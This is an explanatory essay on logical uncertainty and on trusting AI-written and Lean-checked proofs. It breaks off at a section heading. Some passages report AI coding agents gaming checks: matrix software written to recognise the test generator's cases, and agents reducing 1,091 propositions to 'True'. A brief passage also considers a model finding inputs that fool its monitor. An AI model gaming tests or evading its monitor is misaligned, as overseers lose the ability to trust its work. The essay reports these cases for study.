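# Partial confidence in mathematical theorems in reasoning about AI safety

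## Being unsure of a mathematical fact

People and machines often have to act before they know whether a mathematical statement is true. Banks, for example, encrypt their traffic on the unproven assumption that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. The natural way to express partial confidence in such a claim is a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. But the standard theory of credences, the probability calculus, does not allow a person to be 90% sure of a theorem. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this by 1950, and AI safety researchers came to the problem much later. MIRI's *New report* (2015), an announcement from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. They argued that nobody yet had a satisfactory theory of this kind of uncertainty, and that anyone who wants to build highly reliable artificial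 reasoners will need a better one.

### A coin toss and a digit of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs can still be unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss she didn't see, or the computer may calculate whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, which she hasn't worked out.

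A credence of 0.5 looks right in both cases, but different things would change it. She has to look to learn how the coin landed, so her uncertainty about it is *empirical*. The digit of pi follows from things she already knows, and with enough patience she could calculate it. Her uncertainty about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things already known. More thinking could remove it without any new observation.

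Most practical questions involve both empirical and mathematical uncertainty. An engineer who wonders whether a program will crash tomorrow is unsure what inputs it will receive and what the code will do with them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an extreme case in which the uncertainty is all mathematical. An agent is certain of a complete mathematical description of her universe and has nothing left to observe, but she is still unsure of most of the description's consequences.

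Some apparent doubts about mathematics are actually doubts about empirical facts. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives the example of someone who doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces because he doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means. He lacks a fact about English, whereas the person stuck on the digit of pi understands every word of the question.

Mathematical facts are not a matter of chance, but one way to make sense of giving them probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 is to look at many claims together. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the claims to which a calibrated person gives 70% turn out true. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that a reasonable credence that some large number N is prime, before anyone has tried dividing it by anything, is about 1/ln N. This is roughly 1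 in 230 for a number near 10^100. The prime number theorem implies that someone who picks a thousand numbers of that size at random should find about four primes.

The justification is weaker for digits of pi. Almost everyone would assign a probability of 1/10 to the claim that the 10^100th digit is a 7, but this credence relies on the unproven conjecture that the ten digits occur equally often in pi.

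Calibration is also a weak requirement. A person who answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question and to its negation is perfectly calibrated, but their answers give no information about which claims are true.

### Why the probability axioms demand certainty

A *formal system* consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, and a machine can check its proofs. The standard example is *Peano arithmetic* (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers, addition, multiplication and induction. A *proof* in the system is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A *theorem* is a sentence that has a proof in the system. A system is *sound* if all of its theorems are true. Whether a sentence is a theorem therefore depends on the system, but whether it is true does not, and a true sentence of arithmetic may have no proof in PA but have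 one in a stronger system.

A set of credences is *coherent* if it satisfies the axioms of probability. Yuan's version has three axioms: a logical truth gets credence 1, equivalent sentences get equal credence, and the credence in A equals the credence in "A and B" plus the credence in "A and not B".

The usual argument for coherence is a betting argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti devised between the world wars. An agent with incoherent credences is vulnerable to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens.

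Now take an agent who is certain of the axioms of PA. With P for her credence, the difficulty arrives in four steps.

1. By the third axiom, her credences in a sentence and in its negation add up to 1. A contradiction is the negation of a logical truth, so it gets 0.
2. Suppose A implies B. Then "A and not B" is a contradiction, and P(A) = P(A and B). But P(B) is at least P(A and B), since "A and B" is one of the two parts into which B divides. So P(A) ≤ P(B): credence never falls along an implication.
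3. Let T be any theorem of PA, however deep. "If 1+1=2, then T" is a theorem as well, because a proof of T stays a proof when somebody adds an idle premise to it.
4. So P(1+1=2) ≤ P(T). She is certain that 1+1=2, and must be just as certain of T.

Garrabrant and colleagues apply this argument to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove it by writing out the full calculation, so a coherent agent gives it credence 1. If it is false, she gives it credence 0. A credence of 1/10 is therefore incoherent in either case. This holds even if she hasn't noticed the implication, because coherence requires her credences to respect every implication that holds, including those she hasn't found.

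An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, reaches the same problem by a different argument, which relies on the fact that a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose the googolth digit of pi is even, and an agent assigns probability 0.5 to its being odd. "The digit is odd" contradicts the axioms, so given the axioms it implies that she will win a billion dollars. She can't be less confident in a statement than in one that implies it, so she must be at least 50% confident of winning the billion and should pay accordingly for the chance.

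Coherence leaves an agent some mathematical doubt, but not the kind that working mathematicians usually have. Yuan cites a theorem, which he believes is Haim Gaifman's, that coherent credences over PA are equivalent to a probability distribution over the *models* of PA, the structures in which all its axioms hold. Theorems of PA hold in every model, so they get probability 1. The agent can be unsure only of sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, such as the statement that PA is consistent. Mathematicians usually have few doubts about the consistency of arithmetic and many about whether a particular calculation is right.

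Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, imagines a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to work out whether Peirce's law, "((p → q) → p) → p", is a logical truth, which it is. Before she starts on the table she is, say, 70% confident of the law, and her confidence grows as she fills in each of the four rows. Nobody would call her irrational, but her degrees of confidence are incoherent. With 30% confidence in the negation, she should be willing to pay 25 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Peirce's law is false. The ticket can never pay out, so this single bet is a Dutch book, a guaranteed loss.

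Only a bookmaker who has already finished the table could be sure that bet is safe to offer, and the argument seems most open to attack here. It counts a loss as certain when logic guarantees it, even if the student cannot yet see this. Some philosophers keep the demand as a standard for ideal agents, called *logical omniscience*. Others, from Good and Ian Hacking to Pettigrew and Garrabrant's group, weaken coherence so that it requires only what a reasoner's deductions or computing power allow.

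### Four claims about one conjecture

Talk of "confidence in a theorem" can hide at least four different claims:

- The sentence is true.
- The sentence is provable in a given formal system.
- This particular agent would find a proof within its budget of time and money.
- This purported proof, the one on the table, is correct.

If the system is sound, any sentence provable in it is true. A sentence with a correct proof is provable, and an agent can find a proof only if one exists. Anyone who has noticed these implications should therefore give truth the highest credence of the four, and give provability at least as much credence as the correctness of a particular proof or the agent's finding one. These credences can still be very far apart.

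A good test case is the physicist Freeman Dyson's 2005 conjecture that reversing the decimal digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. *A Challenge From Dyson* (2014), a post on a blog about the theory of computation, reprints and discusses it.

Freeman Dyson's case that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five is statistical. The digits of large powers of two show no evident pattern, so they can be treated as random. There are four ten-digit powers of two and two ten-digit powers of five, which makes eight possible matches, each with a chance of about one in nine billion. Longer numbers add little, because every extra digit makes a match about ten times less likely. The chances for all numbers of ten or more digits sum to about 0.93 in a billion, which agrees with Dyson's "less than one in a billion", and a direct check rules out the powers below a billion.

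Dyson then argued that the same randomness makes the conjecture unprovable, because a proof would have to exploit some regularity in the digits, and if the digits behave randomly there is none to exploit. His own comparison case shows that random-looking statistics don't rule out such a regularity. If powers of five are replaced by powers of three, the statistics look much the same, but a proof takes two lines. Reversing a number doesn't change the sum of its digits, so the reverse of a multiple of three is also a multiple of three, and no power of two is a multiple of three.

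Neither half of Dyson's argument is itself a proof. One commenter on the post objected that the digits aren't really random and that exceptions might exist for reasons the model misses. Another noted that 2 × 5 = 10, which ties both kinds of power to decimal notation, and the last five digits of a large power of five do in fact take only eight forms. So a sensible credence in the conjecture should fall well short of 0.999999999; it can't exceed one's trust in the randomness assumption by much. The doubt about unprovability ought to be larger still, since a hidden regularity is just what a clever proof would use. (If the conjecture is false, by contrast, the matter is simple. Some power of two is a counterexample, and writing it out refutes the conjecture.)

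Suppose a stranger posts a thirty-page proof of Dyson's conjecture. A week later, somebody translates it into Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step mechanically, and the proof passes. A careful reader's credences might change as follows, though the numbers are only illustrative.

| Claim | When the draft appears | After Lean accepts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conjecture is true | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
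| It is provable from Lean's axioms | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| A given language model would find a proof for $200 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| The stranger's proof is correct | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The check overturns the reader's opinion about provability and hardly touches her opinion about truth, which was high to begin with.

Only the row about the language model depends on money. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave models 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, each stated in Lean, and asked them to prove each conjecture or its negation. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, or 30%, with a cap of $50 per conjecture. On a random subset of 100 with a cap of $200, the best model, Claude Fable 5, settled 44%. The success rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention before, so the rates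 are weak evidence about famous problems. Raising the cap did not change which conjectures were true or provable. Adamczewski also notes that a few might be independent of Lean's axioms, and no budget would be enough to settle those.

### Where AI safety runs into the problem

Safety researchers often need to predict what an AI system will believe or work out, such as whether a model that can read the code of the program monitoring it will find an input on which the monitor fails. Any such flaw follows from the code, so an agent with coherent credences would be certain of it on first reading. Real systems don't have coherent credences, so a forecaster who treats the model as coherent will wrongly assume it finds every discoverable flaw at once. A forecaster who relies on what human reviewers have found so far may assume it finds too few. Forecasters need a credence that a particular model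 will find a particular flaw with a given amount of computation.

People now also have to decide how far to rely on mathematics produced by AI. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof by an internal system that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, together with a formalisation in Lean. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page manuscript was correct but had so far drawn very little understanding from it.

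On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reported that the proof came with 17 million lines of Lean code and that his peers had yet to check it. James Maynard of Oxford told The New York Times that he thought the proof likely to be correct and was "98 or 99 percent certain", according to PopCrush's *Mathematician Claims AI Helped Crack Math’s Most Infamous Unsolved Problem*. His credence in the hypothesis itself should be at least as high as his credence in the proof, since mathematicians had reasons to believe the hypothesis long before Claude existed. Observator News' *AI ar fi dezlegat un mister vechi de 167 de ani* reported that two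 organisations involved in developing Lean had expressed confidence in the result, but that researchers still had to establish that the code addresses exactly the problem Riemann posed and makes no unjustified assumptions.

An AI may also have to judge a mathematical claim about itself, or about a successor it is helping to build. Its program and input together determine its output, so an AI that knows both can still be unsure of the output because it hasn't computed it, like the person who is unsure of a digit of pi. If a successor reasons better than the AI does, the AI can't expect to compute the successor's output in advance at all. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, calls this problem Vingean reflection and lists it with logical uncertainty among the open questions in designing highly reliable agents. Garrabrant and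 colleagues later constructed an algorithm that assigns credences to sentences about its own credences, and they proved that these assignments become accurate in the long run.

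## How much confidence a proof gives

In the example of Dyson's conjecture, a careful reader gave the stranger's proof a credence of 0.99 after Lean accepted it. She did not give it a credence of 1 because she still had to trust the axioms, the program that checked the steps, and her own reading of the formal statement. Without Lean, she would have had to trust the people who checked the proof by hand.

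### What a checked proof takes on trust

A proof shows only that its conclusion follows from the axioms. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and the related Löb's theorem also limits what it can prove about its own reliability. So some trust in the axioms has to come from outside the system. For Lean, the doubt is small. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that the logic of Lean's previous version is consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent after adding any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals", very large infinite sets whose existence few set theorists regard as a risky assumption. For Dyson's conjecture, the reader needs to trust only that Lean is consistent. If the conjecture were false, Lean could refute it with a counterexample, so if it also proved the conjecture, it would be inconsistent.

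Lean checks every step of a finished proof with a small program called the *kernel*. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is short enough for people to audit, and independent kernels can recheck the proof. The software around the kernel is a bigger worry. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) warns about an optional feature that speeds up calculations but makes proofs depend on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel. Bugs in that larger body of code have allowed "proofs" of a contradiction.

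Somebody still has to read the statement, along with every definition it uses, and judge whether it expresses Dyson's conjecture. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that no machine can take over this step even in principle. Their reason, which they trace to the philosopher James Fetzer, is that a formal check can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement, and someone then has to judge whether the second one expresses the question. This shows that no proof can establish that a formal statement expresses the intended question, but not that only people can judge whether it does. In 2026, language models found mismatches that expert human readers had missed.

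### Hume's argument from fallible checking

Most published proofs have never been checked by a proof assistant's kernel, so readers rely on human checking. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), book 1, part 4, section 1, that such checking can never give certainty, and that on reflection it should give no confidence at all.

1. The rules of a science like arithmetic are certain, but the people who apply them sometimes slip.
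2. So anyone who has finished a demonstration should ask how often reasoning like hers has gone right in the past.
3. The answer is a frequency, which supports only a probability. Her knowledge of the theorem has turned into probable belief.
4. Her estimate of her own reliability is another judgment by the same fallible mind. It needs a correction too, and so does the correction, without end.
5. Each correction lowers her confidence a little, and nothing finite survives an endless series of reductions. In the end no confidence remains.

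Hume didn't think anyone could live by this conclusion. He took it to show that belief depends more on human nature than on reasoning.

The first three steps are well supported. Hume pointed out that a mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows each time he goes over it, and grows again when his friends approve, which would make no sense if he had been certain from the start. Hume argued that even very short proofs leave some doubt. A merchant's long account consists of single additions, so if each addition were perfectly certain, the total would be too, which it is not, and nobody can name the length at which an account stops being certain. This is evidence against perfect certainty, but it doesn't show how small the doubt about one addition is.

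Step 3 does need a correction, because a theorem, like Dyson's conjecture, can deserve more credence than a particular proof of it. With V for "the proof is valid" and T for the theorem,

P(T) = P(V) + P(not V) × P(T given not V).

Suppose a reader is 95% confident that a proof is correct, and would still be 80% confident in the theorem if the proof turned out to be wrong. Her credence in the theorem should be 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99.

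Step 4 is mistaken because doubt about an estimate doesn't always lower it. She may have underrated herself as easily as overrated herself, and if her rate of correct proofs is equally likely to be 93% or 97%, the average is still 95%.

Step 5 is arithmetically wrong. If the first correction takes off one percentage point, the second a tenth of a point, the third a hundredth and so on, the corrections total less than 1.12 points, even if they go on forever. Hume would need a reason why the corrections don't shrink, and he gives none. So his argument shows that a demonstration gives only probability, but not that repeated corrections reduce that probability to zero.

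### A thousand steps

A modern version of Hume's merchant example concerns long proofs. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, each 99.9% reliable, and errors in different steps are independent. The chance that all the steps are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Many published proofs are longer than this, yet mathematicians are far more than 37% confident in them.

One reason is that more than one person checks them. If a second reader catches 90% of the remaining errors, confidence in the proof rises from 37% to about 90%, and a third reader of the same quality raises it to 99%. But real reviewers may be much worse. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that experimenters had planted in a manuscript. Most of those trials come from medical journals, and Gusev and Bernal Neira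 found few comparable measurements for proofs. If mathematical readers also caught only 30%, one reader would raise confidence from 37% to only 50%, and reaching 97% would take ten independent readers.

The way mathematicians use results probably matters more. A false lemma tends to contradict a known example or a theorem proved another way, and people who build on it run into problems. Many errors are also easy to repair, because the author had a sound idea and wrote one line of it badly. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee's questions exposed a serious gap, but Wiles and Richard Taylor closed it the following year. The multiplication above assumes that every error is fatal and that nobody has any other evidence for each step.

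This protection can fail for a long time. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. The theorem turned out to be true anyway, and Heawood used part of Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that a theorem becomes reliable because people read it, doubt it, simplify it and teach it, and that long mechanical verifications never go through this process. Proofs written by AI systems raise the same concern when no kernel has checked them. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt describes errors that readers easily miss, such as citing a known result as stronger than it is or making a crucial mistake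 deep inside a tedious calculation. Having more models check a proof helps less than the same number of independent checks would, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a measurement in which a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about two independent votes.

A kernel removes the difficulty of length almost entirely. It doesn't tire, and its millionth step is as reliable as its first.

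### Forty rounds of a primality test

Evidence for a mathematical claim can be extremely strong without being a proof. The standard example is the Miller-Rabin test, which software uses to find the large primes that encryption needs.

To test whether an odd number n is prime, we write n − 1 as 2^s × d, with d odd. We pick a random base a between 1 and n − 1 and compute the remainder of a^d divided by n. We then square this remainder up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder modulo n each time. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly composite. A composite number can also pass, but Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that it does so for at most a quarter of the possible bases. With 40 independently chosen bases, a composite number passes every round with probability at most 4^-40, or about 8 × 10^-25.

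It is tempting to read 4^-40 as the chance that a number which passed is composite. That chance also depends on how common primes were to begin with. For a random odd number of 1,024 bits the calculation goes like this:

- By the 1/ln N rule, about 1 in 710 whole numbers of that size is prime. Leaving out the even numbers makes it about 1 in 355.
- So for every prime there are about 354 odd composites.
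- The prime always passes. Each composite passes with probability at most 8 × 10^-25.
- The chance that a number which passed is composite is therefore at most about 354 × 8 × 10^-25, or 3 × 10^-22.

The prior makes the bound a few hundred times weaker, which hardly matters here. The prior would matter if the tester's batch contained only composites, since any number that passed would then have passed by mistake.

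For random numbers the true risk is far lower, because most composites fail with nearly every base. Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance showed in 1993 that a random 1,024-bit number that passes a single round is composite with probability below 2^-40, about one in a trillion. Long before forty rounds, a faulty chip or a bug in the test becomes the more likely source of error. Nobody should therefore hold a credence of 1 − 3 × 10^-22 in any computer output. This includes a deterministic proof of primality run on the same machine, and a proof that takes longer to run leaves more time for the hardware to fail.

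Ordinary tests rarely support conclusions as strong as those from Rabin's primality test, whose error bound covers every odd composite and whose bases are picked at random after the number is fixed. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without those two conditions. It examines the top five entries in a public competition for fast matrix software, some of which were built with AI coding agents. All five had passed every accuracy test in the competition, but each failed at least one of 1,050 further cases from the competition's own generator, and the winner failed 155. Four of the five contained special code that recognised the generator's constructions.

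Checking many cases of a conjecture can mislead in a similar way, because the cases that can be checked are all small. The Mertens conjecture, a bound on a sum over the whole numbers up to x, held for every value anyone had computed. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985, but nobody has yet found a specific x at which it fails.

### Does such evidence give knowledge?

Mathematicians generally say that they don't know a statement is true until somebody has proved it, however strong the other evidence. Don Fallis argued in 1997 that they have no good epistemic reason for requiring a proof when the evidence is a probabilistic test like Miller-Rabin. Mathematicians accept long proofs, which also carry a risk of error, often a much greater one than the test does.

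Kenny Easwaran replied in 2009 that proofs have a property he called *transferability*, which means that an expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps of the argument. A list of forty bases for which a number passed a primality test isn't transferable, because the reader must also trust that the tester chose the bases at random. A dishonest tester could construct a composite number and list forty bases for which it passes. A published proof is supposed to convince experts without requiring this kind of trust.

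She could pick forty bases of her own and get evidence as good as the tester's, but she would be running a new test, not reading the old one. Jeffrey Jackson also answered Easwaran, arguing that randomised arguments are transferable on any suitable definition. Even if Easwaran is right, transferability is mainly a reason for journals to prefer proofs, and it doesn't show that the person who ran the test lacks knowledge.

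In 2015, Alexander Paseau argued that non-deductive evidence can give knowledge of a mathematical claim, and that some of what mathematicians regard as deductive knowledge isn't deductive. The second point seems hard to deny. A mathematician who cites a theorem without having read its proof relies on testimony, and few people would deny that she knows the theorem.

The first point raises a familiar problem about lotteries. Someone who holds one ticket in ten million has excellent reason to think it will lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. If a high probability isn't enough for her to know, it is hard to see why a higher one should be enough for the person who ran the primality test. Martin Smith has proposed that what matters is whether an error would need explaining. If a checked proof turns out to be wrong, there is a slip or a bug that explains the error,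 whereas a composite number can pass forty rounds of the test just because somebody picked forty unlucky bases. On that view, the proof supports knowledge and the test doesn't, even if the proof is more likely to be wrong.

The dispute matters little to someone who only has to decide what to do. She should rely on whichever claim is less likely to be wrong, which may well be the one without a proof.

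### What audits of AI-written proofs found

For AI-written mathematics, the main question has been whether the proofs are correct. In February 2026 an internal OpenAI model attempted ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof, and OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI at first thought one of the attempts was likely to be correct, but changed its assessment after experts and others criticised the attempt.

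OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, presents solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing problems, each with a formal proof in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) collected 18 assessments of the ten chapters. No confirmed substantive error in a main result remains after these assessments. This does not show that people have verified all ten proofs, because several assessments checked only parts of an argument. For chapter 8, on a conjecture about the volume of convex bodies, one reviewer found the analysis too compressed to verify and asked for a major revision. Sienicki and Sienicki took part in the reviews and say that they are not independent of them.

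The audit also caught a reviewer's error. In an early report on chapter 6, the reviewer claimed that a condition in a lemma was reversed. The reviewer had worked from text extracted from a PDF, and the extraction had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the original.

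Chapter 4 shows how a claim can gain support while a particular proof of it remains in doubt. It presents counterexamples to Connes's rigidity conjecture in the theory of operator algebras. Within a day, a critic alleged that the groups in the construction failed a condition that the conjecture requires. Others disputed the criticism, and Kallel and El Louadi report that the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later. Meanwhile, another researcher published a separate counterexample with AI assistance. If that one is correct, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's proof fails, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples of this kind.

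OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger and less thoroughly checked. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

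The first errors appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported, citing Retraction Watch, that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, one sign error led to all three withdrawals by invalidating an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Errors in a batch like this are therefore not independent, so counting manuscripts overstates how much separate evidence they provide.

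Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is at best a lower bound on the share that needed correction, because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. Infobae reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The proofs are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

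### Accepted by Lean, and still wrong

A Lean proof can also fall short, most simply by being incomplete. Lean lets users leave a placeholder where an argument is missing and normally warns about it. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) used Lean to list every assumption behind each proof it had accepted from three small models. In one setting, Lean had accepted 44 proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Only 25 of these were real proofs, because the other 19 relied on the placeholder and a known software fault had hidden the warning.

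This share is high, but it is not a general error rate, because the same audit rejected none of the proofs by the other two models and none by DeepSeek's model on the three other benchmarks. The remedy is also easy, since a single command lists the assumptions.

That command can't detect a formal statement that doesn't match the intended claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an experiment with a swarm of AI agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks were accepted because of a shortcut in a definition. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents translated a verified compiler into Lean. The first full audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 propositions to "True", which is trivial to prove. The team restored the propositions before relying on any further checks.

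The mistakes in more careful work are subtler. Kallel and El Louadi give an example from the project that formalised the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The bound on density inside a large ball contained a constant that could vary between packings, but the intended claim needs one constant for all packings. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant". Kallel and El Louadi also list other mismatches, such as a custom definition in place of the standard one, or a narrower range of objects than in the original claim.

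How often this happens depends on who writes the statements and who checks them. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) give perhaps the most telling figure in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, because they were so careful. Over ten months they wrote formal statements of the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal and reviewed each one by hand. They then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalisations (22%), which the team confirmed and fixed. In seven more cases the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false as printed. One inequality, for example, fails when its right-hand side contains the logarithm of 1, which is zero.

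Browning and colleagues also report that FormalConjectures, a separate repository with 3,604 statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by 2 October 2026. That is about one correction for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed more than one.

Automatic checks reduce the risk of accepting a wrong statement, but they also flag correct ones. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) measured the share of accepted statements that were wrong. With a single language model as judge, it ranged from 4.4% to 31% across two models and three datasets. Their method adds numerical tests and a search for empty statements, and it reduced the share to between 1.9% and 9.2%. It also flagged between 15% and 45% of the correct statements, which someone then has to review. All these rates depend on the datasets, which contained many wrong statements.

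One of Mei and Douglas's checks can detect an empty statement. The program replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and runs the old proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, probably because the assumptions contradict each other and so imply everything. They added this check after a model judged a statement about special functions to be faithful and a later review found that the statement's assumptions could not all hold at once.

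Expert readers also disagree about whether a formal statement is faithful. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined formal statements that reviewers had rejected as unfaithful, and found four that Lean could prove equivalent to versions reviewers had accepted. In another case, reviewers had accepted a literal translation of a false statement and rejected a version that added the missing assumption. When a proof matters a lot, it seems sensible to involve someone who knows what the theorem was meant to say. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) did this for a large AI-written proof. One of the people who wrote the original paper helped check the formal statement and every definition it depends on.

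The statements are short but hard to check. Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean files for OpenAI's ten August results and found 20.6 megabytes of proofs but only 55.6 kilobytes of statements. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip more than 99% of the material. But the statements introduce 218 definitions of their own, and the reader has to compare each with its usual meaning. OpenAI's records list the statements as reviewed by AI agents.

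### What a checked proof is worth: an example

Suppose a mathematician gives an open conjecture a credence of 0.6. A model translates it into Lean, and automatic checks accept the translation. Based on figures like those of Mei and Douglas, she estimates a 5% chance that the translation is wrong. The model then finds a proof with no placeholders or extra axioms, and Lean accepts it. She ignores the tiny chance of a fault in Lean's kernel.

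If the statement is right, which has probability 0.95, the conjecture is true. If it is wrong, the proof is no evidence for the conjecture, and her credence stays at 0.6. By the obvious calculation, her credence should be 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98.

This overlooks that the model succeeded. A wrong statement is often easier to prove than the right one, because its assumptions contradict each other or a definition makes it vacuous. Say the model had a 5% chance of proving the right statement, since the conjecture is hard, and a 50% chance of proving a wrong one. In 10,000 such attempts, 9,500 with the right statement and 500 with a wrong one, it would prove the right statement 475 times and a wrong one 250 times. So 250 of the 725 accepted proofs, or 34%, would be proofs of a wrong statement. Her credence in the conjecture should be 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.6, or about 0.86.

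| Wrong statements before the attempt | Chance of proving the right statement | Chance of proving a wrong one | Wrong statements among accepted proofs | Credence in the conjecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 0.98 |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 34% | 0.86 |
| 22% | 5% | 50% | 74% | 0.70 |

The last row uses the rate that Browning and colleagues found after manual review. It is probably too pessimistic for their dataset, because a mistake in a careful formalisation doesn't usually make the theorem easy. The success rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. In general, though, an unexpected proof should make her more suspicious of the statement when the conjecture is harder.

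She can reduce this risk by having an expert check the statement. If the expert catches nine wrong statements in ten and never rejects a right one, the expert would pass 25 of the 250 wrong statements in the example and all 475 right ones. The share of wrong statements would fall back to 5%, and the credence in the conjecture would return to 0.98. Running the proof through a second kernel would leave the share at 34%, because a valid proof of the wrong statement passes every kernel.

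## Knowing a fact and being able to derive it

If the conjecture in the last example is provable, it followed from the axioms long before any model found a proof. Every mathematician who accepted those axioms had all the premises, but it would be odd to say that they all knew the conclusion. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much of the derivation a person or machine must have done, or be able to do, to count as knowing a fact.

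### Why the standard model makes everyone omniscient

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed the standard formal model of knowledge in 1962. It uses *possible worlds*, which are complete and consistent ways things could be. An agent's information rules out some worlds, and she knows a claim if it is true in every world that remains. Someone who has seen only that a playing card is red knows it isn't a spade but doesn't know it is a heart, because it is a diamond in some of the remaining worlds.

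The model implies *logical omniscience*: an agent knows every logical consequence of what she knows. The argument takes three steps.

1. Suppose she knows A and B, which together entail C. Then A and B are true in every world she hasn't ruled out.
2. "Entail" means that no possible world makes A and B true and C false.
3. So C is true in every world she hasn't ruled out, and she knows C.

In Hintikka's possible-worlds model of knowledge, everyone knows all logical and mathematical truths, because these truths hold in every possible world. Soysal (2023), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, gives the example of Ola, who knows that her school has 6,299 students. Since 6,299 is prime in every world, the model implies that Ola knows the number of students is prime. In reality, she could order the right amount of school gear and still be unable to answer when somebody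 asks whether the number is prime.

One remedy is to add *impossible worlds*, in which 6,299 may be composite. Step 3 then fails, because C can be false in an impossible world that Ola hasn't ruled out. (Some theories of probability for limited reasoners use the same device.) But if any set of sentences can count as a world, the model puts no limits on what people know. For example, Ola could know that it is cold and wet without knowing that it is cold. The model therefore needs a rule for which worlds she can rule out, and most later proposals base that rule on what she can compute.

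### An algorithm that answers "Yes"

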